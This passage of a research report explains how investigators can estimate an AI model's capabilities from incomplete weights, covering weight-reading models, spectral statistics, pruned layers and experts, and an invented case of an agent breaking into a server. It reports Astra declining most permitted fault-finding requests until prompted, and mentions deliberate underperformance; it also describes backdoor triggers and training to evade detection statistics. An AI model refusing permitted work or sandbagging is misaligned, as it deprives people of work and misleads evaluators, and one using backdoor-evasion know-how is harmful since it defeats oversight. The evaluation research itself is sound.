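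Suppose the investigators in the invented case can work out the model's size from their two weight files but don't recognise the model. The weights carry no date, but the model must have existed by the time of the attack. If its design includes a feature that first became public eleven months before the attack, it was probably trained within those eleven months, unless its developer had already been using the feature privately. At a sixfold yearly gain, that window leaves about a fivefold uncertainty in compute. Finding the developer's name or the files' creation dates might narrow the estimate more than an exact parameter count would. The investigators could then expect the agent to perform roughly like that developer's other models of the same size and period on broad tests, though special training on code could have made it considerably better at breaking into servers.

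## Judging ability from weights without running the model

With a complete set of weights, the right code and enough hardware, an estimator can run a model and test it. Otherwise, the estimator can only study the weights themselves. If two models of the same size and shape differ in ability, the difference must come from the values of their weights. But *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have typically treated weights as the end product of training and concentrated on data, features and architectures. Methods for interpreting the values are still immature, and most have been tested on networks far smaller than any commercial language model.

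### Statistical predictors

One approach is to train many small networks, measure each one's accuracy, and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from simple statistics of the weights, such as their mean and variance in each layer. Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) did this with about 120,000 small image classifiers. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that these formulas predicted performance with an *R*² of at least 0.98.

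This is very accurate, but the formula may not depend on what a network computes. Networks in such a collection differ in settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, which affect both their accuracy and the typical size of their weights. The formula's predictions could simply reflect these differences in training. As a control in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) shuffled the values within each array of a ten-class image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 8%. Shuffling doesn't change an array's mean, variance or range, so a formula that used only these statistics would predict the same accuracy before and after the shuffle.

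Using this method on large language models would require many of them, with known scores and comparable training. Kabra and colleagues note that the evidence comes from small models and that no one has verified whether weights reveal as much in large language models.

Spectral methods avoid the need for a collection by looking at the structure of each weight matrix. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) used this approach, which is available in a tool called WeightWatcher. For a matrix *W* with *N* rows, it calculates the eigenvalues λ of

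*X* = *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*/*N*

These measure how strongly the matrix amplifies its input in different directions. If the weights are independent random numbers of similar size, the eigenvalues stay within a limited band. Training produces some that are much larger, and the density of these large eigenvalues often falls off roughly as a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ<sup>−α</sup>

The exponent α is small if there are many very large eigenvalues and large if there are few. To estimate it, the analyst picks a cutoff λ<sub>min</sub>, takes the *n* eigenvalues above it and calculates

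α = 1 + *n* / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln(λ<sub>*i*</sub>/λ<sub>min</sub>)

For 50 such eigenvalues, α is 3 if the logarithms add up to 25, and 5 if they add up to 12.5. The tool's developers regard values between about 2 and 6 as typical of well-trained layers.

Martin and colleagues compared hundreds of public models. Measures based on the exponent α were better than measures of the weights' overall size at ranking models within a series that shared an architecture, and at separating well-trained models from poorly trained ones. The original GPT, for example, tended to have larger exponents than GPT-2, which was trained on much more text.

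This method suits fragments because each layer has its own exponent, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it. In the invented case, the investigators could calculate α for every layer in their two files. A normal value would suggest that those layers were properly trained. But it wouldn't give a test score, and the investigators would have no other models in the series to rank this one against.

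More recent work has used spectral statistics for the narrower purpose of detecting poisoned adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). Kabra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pitzalis and others, which found that the detectors' success on familiar attacks didn't generalize to unfamiliar ones.

### A language model trained to read weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another network's weights. Their reader, which has three billion parameters, normally receives each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. To feed it a weight matrix, the researchers turn each row *r* into a vector of the same length:

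*v* = *Pr* + τ

Here *P* is a learned projection, and τ is a learned label for the matrix the row came from. The reader then processes these vectors along with a question in ordinary English.

The researchers first tested whether the reader could work out what a network would do. The networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters that sort four-token inputs into ten classes. After about 2,000 training steps, the reader fairly suddenly learned to multiply a row of weights by an input vector. But when it had to carry out a whole block of operations at once, its accuracy stayed at 45% because it had learned to use only the input and ignore the weights. The block adds its result to its input, so the input alone is enough to get 45.1% of the answers right.

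The solution was to have the reader handle one matrix at a time, in five passes, while ordinary code did the steps in between and passed on the results. With this help, the reader predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy. That is strong evidence that it could read individual matrices, but the method isn't a practical way to find out what a network does, because ordinary code could have run the whole network.

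Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to look for signs of abnormal training. They wanted to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. Ordinary testing usually misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. The researchers trained the reader on about 4,400 networks with harmless defects, such as units that never activate, and included backdoored networks only in the final test.

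The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Type of backdoor | Best hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with training to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.52 | 0.74 |
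| Trigger at the start, with a much weaker effect on training | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic in the table combines two measurements of the attention matrices, where a trigger at the start of the input leaves the clearest traces. It does slightly better than the reader on the backdoors it is suited to, but no better than guessing on the last two. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would therefore do better with the reader.

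False alarms are still a serious problem. In a separate test with triggers only at the start, the reader caught 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because feeding in every row becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 58 million times as large as the networks in these tests.

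### General-purpose readers

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra could read weights without special training (reported in Hindustan Times, *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*). They printed the weights of four small game-playing networks as text and asked Astra which game each had learned. Without tools or a list of candidates, Astra correctly named Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Kundu (2026) notes in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that most of the post's tests had one to four attempts, no stated grading rules and no controls for answers based on prior expectations.

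A reader can name the right game without having learned anything from the weights. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the weight values or include untrained networks and see whether the reader still confidently names a game, which would show that it is guessing.

The MIT result passed the shuffling test. Goworek and colleagues gave the four networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and both named the game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the values within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

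Much of the information was in the first layer. The networks' input was a ten-by-ten board with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt identified each channel. If a kind of object never appears in a square during training, the weights from that input keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a map of where each kind of object appeared. People can recognise Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze from a simple heatmap of these weights.

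Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to test whether Astra could read more than this map. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player had to walk to a mole and then choose "do nothing" to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another, the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra described the movement quite accurately but never identified the firing, and it called the game Frogger every time. In the third, "up" and "down" fired shots instead of moving the player, which Astra identified in one of three attempts.

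These errors matter for judging capabilities because an estimator needs to know what the system's actions accomplish, not just where it acts. Astra came closest to detecting a difference in skill with a Whac-A-Mole network that had trained for a hundredth as long. That network used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six.

Results also depend heavily on which model reads the weights. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 attempts, but it did almost as well on shuffled weights, with 4 of 14. Given shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. Without a shuffled control, an investigator could easily have believed its answers.

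### Prior-driven answers

Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that played Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout, instead of a board. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man. It found which bytes had the largest weights, but for Pong and Breakout it identified the game mostly by matching those bytes to published maps of Atari memory that it remembered. For Ms. Pac-Man it found the important bytes but had no map that fitted them.

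Another of Kundu's tests shows how a badly chosen set of networks can hide guessing. Kundu trained networks on four simple control problems and added unused inputs and outputs to give all four the same shape. This happened to be the natural shape for one of the problems, LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and would have had a perfect score if the test had used only the LunarLander network. In a second version with a different shape, Claude gave another default answer in 21 of 28 attempts. In that version, it was right all seven times it mentioned unused inputs and wrong the other 21 times.

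Claude recognised all ten untrained networks across Kundu's tests. Recognising an untrained network is easier than identifying a network's task, because common software picks starting weights from a known range and training moves them out of it. Ahmed found that Claude could also estimate how little training a network had received. Some image networks keep a running variance that starts at 1. Each update multiplies the old value by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the new measurement. If the new measurements are small, the value after *n* updates is about 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Claude found values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, and correctly inferred about three updates.

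Claude was much worse at interpreting networks that had finished training. Ahmed gave it an image classifier that was 99.57% accurate at recognising types of land in satellite photographs. Claude said, with 70% confidence, that the network recognised animals, and took the output for "trees" to mean "frog". In another test, Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal pictures. Claude found the group of four outputs that belonged together but named them according to the usual order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, without tools, but the errors follow a pattern in which Claude finds real structure in the numbers and then gives it a familiar name.

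### Reading only the middle layers

One of the MIT tests closely resembles an investigation with incomplete files. Takehi and colleagues trained three character-level language models with 7.2 million parameters each, one each on Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). They gave Astra only the four middle layers, without the embedding table or output matrix. The files no longer showed which numbers stood for which characters, and nobody could have run the models on text. Astra correctly named the language in both attempts for each model. It also listed exactly the attention heads that the researchers had found to be copying heads.

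A copying head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current character and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. It normally relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the character before it. An analyst can look for such pairs without running the model. For each head, one product of weight matrices determines where it looks and another determines what information it passes on. If *A* is the matrix for what an early head passes on and *B* the matrix for where a later head looks, a common measure of how well they fit together is

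‖*BA*‖ / (‖*B*‖‖*A*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. A value well above that of random matrices suggests that the later head uses the earlier head's output.

Kundu repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on three new models. Claude received 64 arrays with neutral names, about 7.1 million weights in all, and had five attempts at each model. It could use Python to do calculations on the arrays, but it could not run the model or any of its layers. The question about language had no list of options. Kundu had already run the complete models to identify the heads that did the copying.

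Claude included the true copying head in all 15 attempts. It named only that head every time for the romaji model, but for the other two models it usually added some heads that copied only weakly. Claude came up with the matrix multiplication method on its own.

Claude answered "English" all 15 times it was asked for the language, so its five correct answers for the English model are no evidence that it could tell the language from the weights. It did find a relevant difference, estimating that the Python model used the equivalent of 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others only 26 to 38. But it decided that the Python figure didn't fit source code, and it never considered romanised Japanese. Its stated confidence was only 0.3 to 0.4, so it did signal some uncertainty.

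The two studies had different results on whether a reader can recover the training language from middle layers. Astra may be better at this, or the MIT networks may have been easier. Astra's six correct answers also cover only three networks, and someone guessing among three languages would get all three networks right one time in 27. The evidence about copying heads is much stronger, because two readers found them in six networks and the researchers could check each answer by measurement.

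An investigator could find these heads in the two recovered files of the invented case if the files contained both the early and the later head of a pair. The investigator would learn little about the agent's abilities from them, though, because language models generally, including the small ones in these tests, have copying heads.

### Finding hidden behaviour

The studies also got different results on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, one of them sycophantic, and it failed to identify the sycophantic one in all four attempts. In Kundu's version of the test, Claude succeeded in all six attempts.

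The results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Kundu gave Claude the embedding table and vocabulary as well as the layers. With these, Claude could calculate which tokens each head tended to copy, and it looked for heads that copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". The MIT post doesn't say clearly what Astra received. Kundu's sycophantic models had also learned to repeat the user's suggested answer every time, often as a label of this kind, which made the difference unusually easy to detect. The six successes came from just three pairs of models, and Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair. Three correct guesses would happen by chance one time in eight.

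When Astra and Claude could see where each model's attention went on test prompts, Astra got all three pairs right and Claude again got six out of six. Kundu checked on new prompts whether the heads Claude had named attended more to the user's suggestion. All six answers passed when Claude had seen the attention patterns, and none passed when it had worked from the weights alone, although a test of attention couldn't directly confirm its claims about copying.

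Goworek and colleagues gave Astra a harder task, with no code and no way to run the models. Astra received two language models of 190 million parameters and had to identify the one the researchers had poisoned to write gibberish after a trigger word. It was right in all ten attempts when the poison had been part of training from the start. When the researchers had added the poison afterwards, Astra was right in only seven, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

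Astra never found the trigger. In the ten successful attempts, it noticed that a few rare tokens had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but looked untrained in the clean one. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. In a further test, Astra picked out the malicious one of two adapters in 23 of 32 cases, but never explained what the adapter did. When one adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance.

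In all these tests the reader had two models to compare and knew that one of them was bad. Investigators rarely have a clean version of the model they are studying. They might if the recovered files were an altered copy of a public model, and then they could at least start with the weights that had been changed.

### Whether access to the weights helps

A reader that runs code on the weights may succeed because it can run calculations rather than because it can see the weights. Liu and Yang (2026) separated these two explanations in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. In some of the data, they planted an artificial relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Astra then had to describe what each network had learned.

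Without tools, the AI model recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six attempts, and its estimates of the effect's strength varied widely. By its own account, it couldn't do all the arithmetic, so it used an approximation around one typical patient. This limit is consistent with Oksanen (2026), *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, in which Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both correctly read a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor.

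When Liu and Yang gave Astra a calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. In some of these runs the calculator held the weights, and in others it only returned the network's prediction for any patient Astra chose. Astra did equally well both ways, so access to the weights had no measurable benefit.

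Large language models are much harder to explore through queries than Liu and Yang's networks, the largest of which had only 20 inputs and responded smoothly to most of them. A modest number of well-chosen patients therefore revealed almost everything about those networks. With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, there are about 40 billion possible two-token inputs, and a backdoor may respond to only one phrase, so weights could still reveal behaviour that queries would miss. For ordinary abilities, the study is a good reason to run a model whenever possible, but an investigator with incomplete files can't do so.

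The instructions given to the model reading the weights also affected the results. In Liu and Yang's tests without tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a fault, usually arguing that the question had no unique answer. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24. Someone who relies on a language model to read weights therefore has to prompt it in a way that brings out its abilities, or its refusal may be mistaken for a lack of evidence in the weights.

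### Blocked and missing abilities

An estimator most needs to know whether a model that fails at a task lacks the ability or has it but can't use it. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, scored badly on mathematics partly because it kept repeating itself, and its score rose sharply after an edit to the weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether AI agents can make this distinction from the weights. Its 42 tasks use networks with 2,000 to seven billion parameters. In five of the tasks, the agent has to decide whether an edit could restore a blocked skill or whether the model never learned what the skill requires.

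Three Claude models averaged between 0.49 and 0.50, about what random guessing would give. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.18. These two scores may be low partly because an attempt gets zero if it ends without a valid answer or if the software flags it as possible cheating. But GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average on the benchmark's ten reading tasks, at 0.93, compared with 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. Those tasks include identifying what a small network learned to do and finding copying heads. Doing well on them evidently doesn't mean that an agent can tell a hidden ability from a missing one.

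None of these studies used weights alone to predict a large language model's test score. Statistical predictors have ranked small networks or members of one model series, and the AI readers mostly identified tasks, components or signs of tampering. In the invented case, the investigators might learn that the layers in their two files look well trained and contain copying heads. Almost any competent language model would pass both checks, so the results would barely change the odds that the agent has a particular skill. The investigators' estimate would still depend mainly on the model's size, date and developer.

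## Allowing for the parts that are missing

An estimator who has most of a system may be able to run and test it, but the result describes the incomplete system. Missing parts usually lower the score, but the number of missing weights is a poor guide to how much. One model can stop working after losing 0.5% of its weights, while another can lose half its experts and still write code almost as well as before.

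### Tokeniser, embedding table and precision

Without the right tokeniser, a model receives the wrong numbers. If it learned that token 5,000 means "bridge" and the substitute uses 5,000 for "purple", the model processes unrelated words and does no better than guessing. This failure is easy to detect from the model's loss. A model that gives all *V* tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln *V*, or about 12.2 for gpt-oss-120b's 201,088 tokens. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's loss by this number, so that 1 means random guessing. An estimator can calculate the same ratio on ordinary text with each candidate tokeniser. If it stays near or above 1, the test scores show only that the setup is broken. The number of rows in the output matrix rules out most candidates, and trying the rest takes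 little compute.

The embedding table is just as necessary, because the model can't take in any text without it. In gpt-oss-120b it has 0.58 billion parameters, about 0.5% of the total. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding table and the output matrix, so a copy of either can replace the other. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public model's table may also work. Kundu, for example, left the embedding table unchanged when fine-tuning the Gemma models. Otherwise the estimator would have to train a new table, which is much harder.

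Losing numerical precision usually does less damage. If *b* bits cover the range from −*m* to *m* evenly, the stored values are 2*m*/(2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1) apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most half of that. The largest error is therefore 17 times greater with four bits than with eight, although practical formats reduce it by scaling small groups of weights separately. Large models can still work well at four bits. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) used a four-bit copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 as a baseline, and it solved 55% of SWE-bench Verified. Testing a low-precision copy probably understates the original a little. Testing the original overstates the deployed system if the operator ran a heavily compressed copy.

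### Missing layers

A model can often still run when some of its layers are missing, because each layer adds its result to its input:

*x*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *f*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

If layer ℓ is missing, *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> passes straight to the next layer. It has the right length, but its values differ from those the next layer learned to expect. The damage should be small if the missing layers changed the vector very little. Gromov and colleagues measured the change over *n* layers as an angle:

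*d* = (1/π) arccos[ *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> · *x*<sub>ℓ+*n*</sub> / (‖*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>‖ ‖*x*<sub>ℓ+*n*</sub>‖) ]

"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" describes an experiment that removed the block of layers with the smallest angle between its input and output, then repaired the model with a short round of fine-tuning. The block was usually deep in the model but didn't include the last layer. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed roughly level as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models of the time.

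Those models are now old, and MMLU turned out to be less sensitive to missing layers than some other tests. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell as soon as any layers were missing. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between MMLU and maths scores in models that reason at length. As layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, collapsed after one layer and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. In another test, which varied how long the model could reason, Qwen3-8B still did fairly well with one layer missing, but with two or three missing, extra reasoning no longer helped much.

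One explanation is that small errors build up over a long answer. Suppose every step has to be right, and damage raises the chance of an error from 0.01% to 0.1% per step. This hardly matters for a one-step answer, but the chance of getting 1,000 steps right falls from 90% to 37%. Gromov and colleagues had evidence against this explanation. Llama 2-70B kept its MMLU accuracy for a while even when it had to write out its reasoning, whereas its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell immediately. They suspected that deep layers matter for reasoning itself rather than for long answers. Both explanations may be true, since AIME solutions run to thousands of tokens and MMLU explanations are probably much shorter.

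A model repaired by further training can have a low loss without regaining its old abilities. Fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens brought the loss of Gromov and colleagues' models almost back to normal, but it didn't restore MMLU accuracy in models that had lost too many layers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on up to 10,000 worked solutions. This helped most when two or three layers were missing, but the models still performed far worse than the originals, and the gap widened as they reasoned for longer. Retraining on a much larger scale might have worked.

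In these experiments the researchers chose which layers to remove, and they mostly chose ones that mattered little. A lost file may contain any layers. Six consecutive layers of gpt-oss-120b, about as many as one of its files can hold, are 17% of the total. If the missing layers came from deep in the model, the rest might still do quite well on MMLU, and an estimator could wrongly conclude that little was missing. Without the first six layers, the model would probably be useless.

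### Missing experts

Experts are easier to do without, because the router can send a token to the next-ranked expert instead. Files often hold whole layers, so losing a file usually means losing all of a layer's experts. Losing only some of a layer's experts is more likely when a model is running on many machines. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that divides the experts among many chips and keeps copies of the attention weights elsewhere. Someone who seized only some of the machines could therefore have all the attention weights but only some of the experts.

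Most research on removing experts aims to make models cheaper to run. Lasby and colleagues give each expert *j* a score equal to its average contribution to the tokens it processes:

*S<sub>j</sub>* = (1/|*X<sub>j</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*x*∈*X<sub>j</sub>*</sub> *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) ‖*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)‖

Here *X<sub>j</sub>* is the set of tokens that the router sends to the expert, *g<sub>j</sub>* is the weight it gives the expert's result, and ‖*f<sub>j</sub>*‖ is the size of that result. The method, REAP, removes the lowest-scoring experts from each layer without retraining the model afterwards. With half its experts removed this way, Qwen3-Coder-480B did almost as well as before on programming tests. Removing the least-used half instead destroyed its ability to program, probably because some rarely used experts are specialized.

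Li and colleagues tested something closer to accidental loss. They disabled every *n*th expert in DeepSeek V3, regardless of importance, and compared this with disabling the experts that each test used most.

| Model and test | Experts lost | Which ones | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, GSM8K | 1 in 32 | Every 32nd | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, GSM8K | Half | Every second | 64.1% | 52.3% |
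| DeepSeek V3, GSM8K | Half | Most used | 64.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, programming | Half | Lowest REAP scores | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, programming | Half | Least used | 63.6% | 1.0% |

Removing every second expert had only a mild effect, but that may not hold for other models or longer tasks. Nine of the ten scores that Li and colleagues report come from multiple-choice tests. *SHAPE* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which experts to remove and reports that removing them at random does more harm than removing those the router uses least. The table shows that even removing the least-used experts can be disastrous.

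A few experts matter far more than the rest. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found 10 such experts among the 15,677 in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These 10 produce extremely large values that attention in later layers depends on. When the researchers removed them, R1's score on the maths test MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. R1 scored 98.0% when they removed random experts instead.

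If a model has *k* such experts and loses a share *r* of all its experts at random, the chance that all *k* survive is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *k* = 10, the chance that no critical expert is lost is 73% if one expert in 32 is missing and only 0.1% if half are. DeepSeek V3 and R1 come from the same base model, and Su and colleagues found in other models that post-training doesn't change which experts are critical. Disabling half of V3's experts therefore very probably removed some critical ones, yet V3 still solved most of the GSM8K problems it had solved before. Perhaps losing some critical experts is much less harmful than losing all of them, or short problems depend on them less. If a model descends from a public one, an estimator can find the critical experts in the public version, then check whether any are missing.

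Apart from these few, missing experts are hard to connect to particular abilities. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a programming model that kept only a quarter of its experts. The original model had sent about half of its routing weight to the deleted experts. That share was only one percentage point higher on problems the reduced model failed than on those it solved. The damage seems to have been a general loss of capacity, so a list of the missing experts wouldn't have shown which problems the model would fail.

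A damaged model can also seem to have lost ability when it mainly has trouble with format. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested reduced models on tasks from a web-hosting company. After REAP removed half its experts, Qwen3-30B kept 99% of its average score on classification and similar tasks but only 70% on writing tasks. About 90% or more of each significant loss on marketing emails came from failures to meet requirements, such as invalid data formats, faulty mobile layouts or text that never stopped. An estimator should therefore score content separately from format.

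Removing parts of a model can raise its score. Removing a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts improved its score on finding brand names by 3.9 points. Every text in the test contained a brand name, but the full model too often answered that there was none. The reduced model named a brand more often, so it might have done worse on texts without one.

### A missing adapter or missing post-training

A common kind of adapter changes a weight matrix *W* by adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

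*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

where *s* is a fixed scale. For a square matrix of width 2,880, an adapter of rank 16 has 92,160 parameters, about 1% as many as the matrix itself. An adapter without its base model can't process text, although its shapes do give the base model's width. A base model without its adapter is more misleading because it runs normally and nothing seems to be missing. Its scores may be too low if the adapter taught it a skill, or too high if the adapter suppressed one.

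If post-training is missing, the model may continue a question instead of answering it, or fail to stop. Showing it a few worked examples often gets better answers, and modest fine-tuning can teach it to follow instructions. Neither step will recreate the long reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, so the complete system could still be far more capable than the estimator's version.

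### A small fix that is missing

A complete model can still score badly because of a fault that someone else could fix. In thinking mode, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to repeat itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. According to Kundu's account of the MIT study, this happened in 93.0% of its answers on MATH-500, where it scored 7.9%.

GPT-6 Astra, which could run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times, traced the repetition to one direction in the vectors that layers 15 and 19 produce. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edit raised the model's score to 48.1% and reduced the share of answers that reached the limit to 33.1%. When Astra had only 10 or 25 practice runs, the edited model scored only 12.3% and 14.1%, respectively. An evaluator who stopped there would have seriously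 underestimated the model.

Kundu repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% with a different edit. Claude rescaled the final normalisation layer, which sets the size of the vector *h* just before the output matrix. It also changed the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Multiplying *h* by a constant *c* multiplies every logit by *c*, so the odds between tokens *i* and *j* become

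exp[*c*(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*)]

If the logits differ by 2, the odds are 7.4 to 1. With *c* = 0.5 they are only 2.7 to 1, so the model is more likely to leave a loop. A user can get the same effect by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. When Kundu applied the rescaling alone, the score reached 20.9–22.1%. About a third of the improvement therefore needed no change to the weights.

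Goworek and colleagues cite Pyke (2026), who found that the gain from the MIT edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. The original 7.9% gain was partly a result of how the researchers ran the model. The edit seems to have let Qwen3.5-0.8B use mathematical ability it already had.

The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, which reached its token limit in only 8.5% of answers. Astra's edits left its MATH-500 score between 7.0% and 7.7%, compared with 6.8% before, and Kundu found no improvement either. A rough calculation would have predicted the difference. Suppose that a model scores *s*, that a share *u* of its answers reach the limit and count as wrong, and that a repair affects only those answers. The repaired score *s*′ must then satisfy

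*s* ≤ *s*′ ≤ *s* + *u*

The upper limit is about 15% for Gemma and 100% for Qwen. The calculation doesn't show whether a repair exists. The models that Wang and colleagues damaged by removing layers also repeated themselves, and changing the temperature or penalising repetition didn't fix them. Repetition is a reason to look for a repair, but it may also be a sign of lost ability.

### Scaffold, scoring and computing budget

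Missing software can matter as much as missing weights. A model might solve 60% of a set of interactive puzzles with a basic harness and 95% with one that keeps better track of long sessions. An estimator who had the weights but only the basic harness might conclude that 40% of the puzzles were beyond the model. The 60% score would be fairer for comparing it with other models tested in the basic harness, but the 95% score would better show what it can do when properly equipped.

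Scoring rules are also part of the setup. Qwen3-30B often left out the outermost tags of an email's code. The company's usual rules gave such emails no marks, and the model averaged 26.1 out of 100. After Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed this rule and one about unsubscribe links, the same answers averaged 70.2.

If nobody knows the operator's computing budget, a test may give the model too little time or too few attempts. In one experiment by Goworek and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had to write the weights of a network that plays a game. In five of nine runs, it used its whole allowance on reasoning and never wrote the network. Scoring those runs as zero would be correct for that allowance, but two of the networks it finished for a mirrored version of Breakout scored about 450.

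Repeated attempts have a simple effect if they are independent. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

In the invented case, the agent broke into the web server on its thirty-first attempt. If its chance was 5% each time, it had an 80% chance of getting in within 31 attempts. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have seen it fail 95% of the time. This calculation overstates the benefit of extra attempts when they tend to fail for the same reason. Extra attempts also can't make up for serious damage to a model. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with two or more layers removed remained well below the full model on the AIME, even with 32 attempts per problem.

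### Reporting two estimates

The estimator should list every missing part and ask who could replace it and at what cost. The answers depend partly on whether a related model is publicly available.

| Missing part | Possible replacement | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | A public one with the same vocabulary size | Low if one fits |
| Embedding table | The output matrix or a public relative's table | Low if one fits, otherwise high |
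| A few layers | A public relative's layers, or fine-tuning across the gap | Low with a relative; otherwise long reasoning may not recover |
| Some experts | A public relative's experts, or the router's next choices | Low unless critical experts are missing |
| Adapter | Another one trained for the same task | Moderate, with uncertain results |
| Post-training | Worked examples or fine-tuning | Low for following instructions, high for advanced reasoning |
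| Small fix | New sampling settings or a small edit | Low once somebody finds it |
| Scaffold | A public or purpose-built one | Moderate, depending on the task |
| Computing budget | Higher limits and more attempts | Rises with use |

The report should then give one estimate for the system as found and another for the system as completed, listing the assumed repairs and their cost. Suppose a recovered model solves 12% of a set of maths problems, with 60% of its answers reaching the token limit, and better sampling settings raise the score to 40%. The estimate is 12% as found and at least 40% as completed. Fixing the unfinished answers alone couldn't raise the score above 72%, but new post-training or a better scaffold might. None of these corrections addresses a model that deliberately underperforms, since it may have no missing parts.

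The two estimates can differ greatly. In the invented case, two of nine weight files can't be used to answer any questions, so the estimate as found is close to zero. The agent that broke into the server evidently had a working model, so the completed estimate applies to it. The estimate as found would apply to a thief who had copied only those two files, but if they matched a public model, the thief could download the other seven.

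## Predicting many results from a few

Someone estimating a model's capabilities sometimes has a few of its test results but can't run the model to get more. A transcript may contain the model's answers to a handful of questions, or a leaked document may list its scores on three or four benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few results can predict many more. The predictions are least reliable when the model is unlike any tested before or when someone else has chosen which results to reveal.

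### From a few answers to an ability

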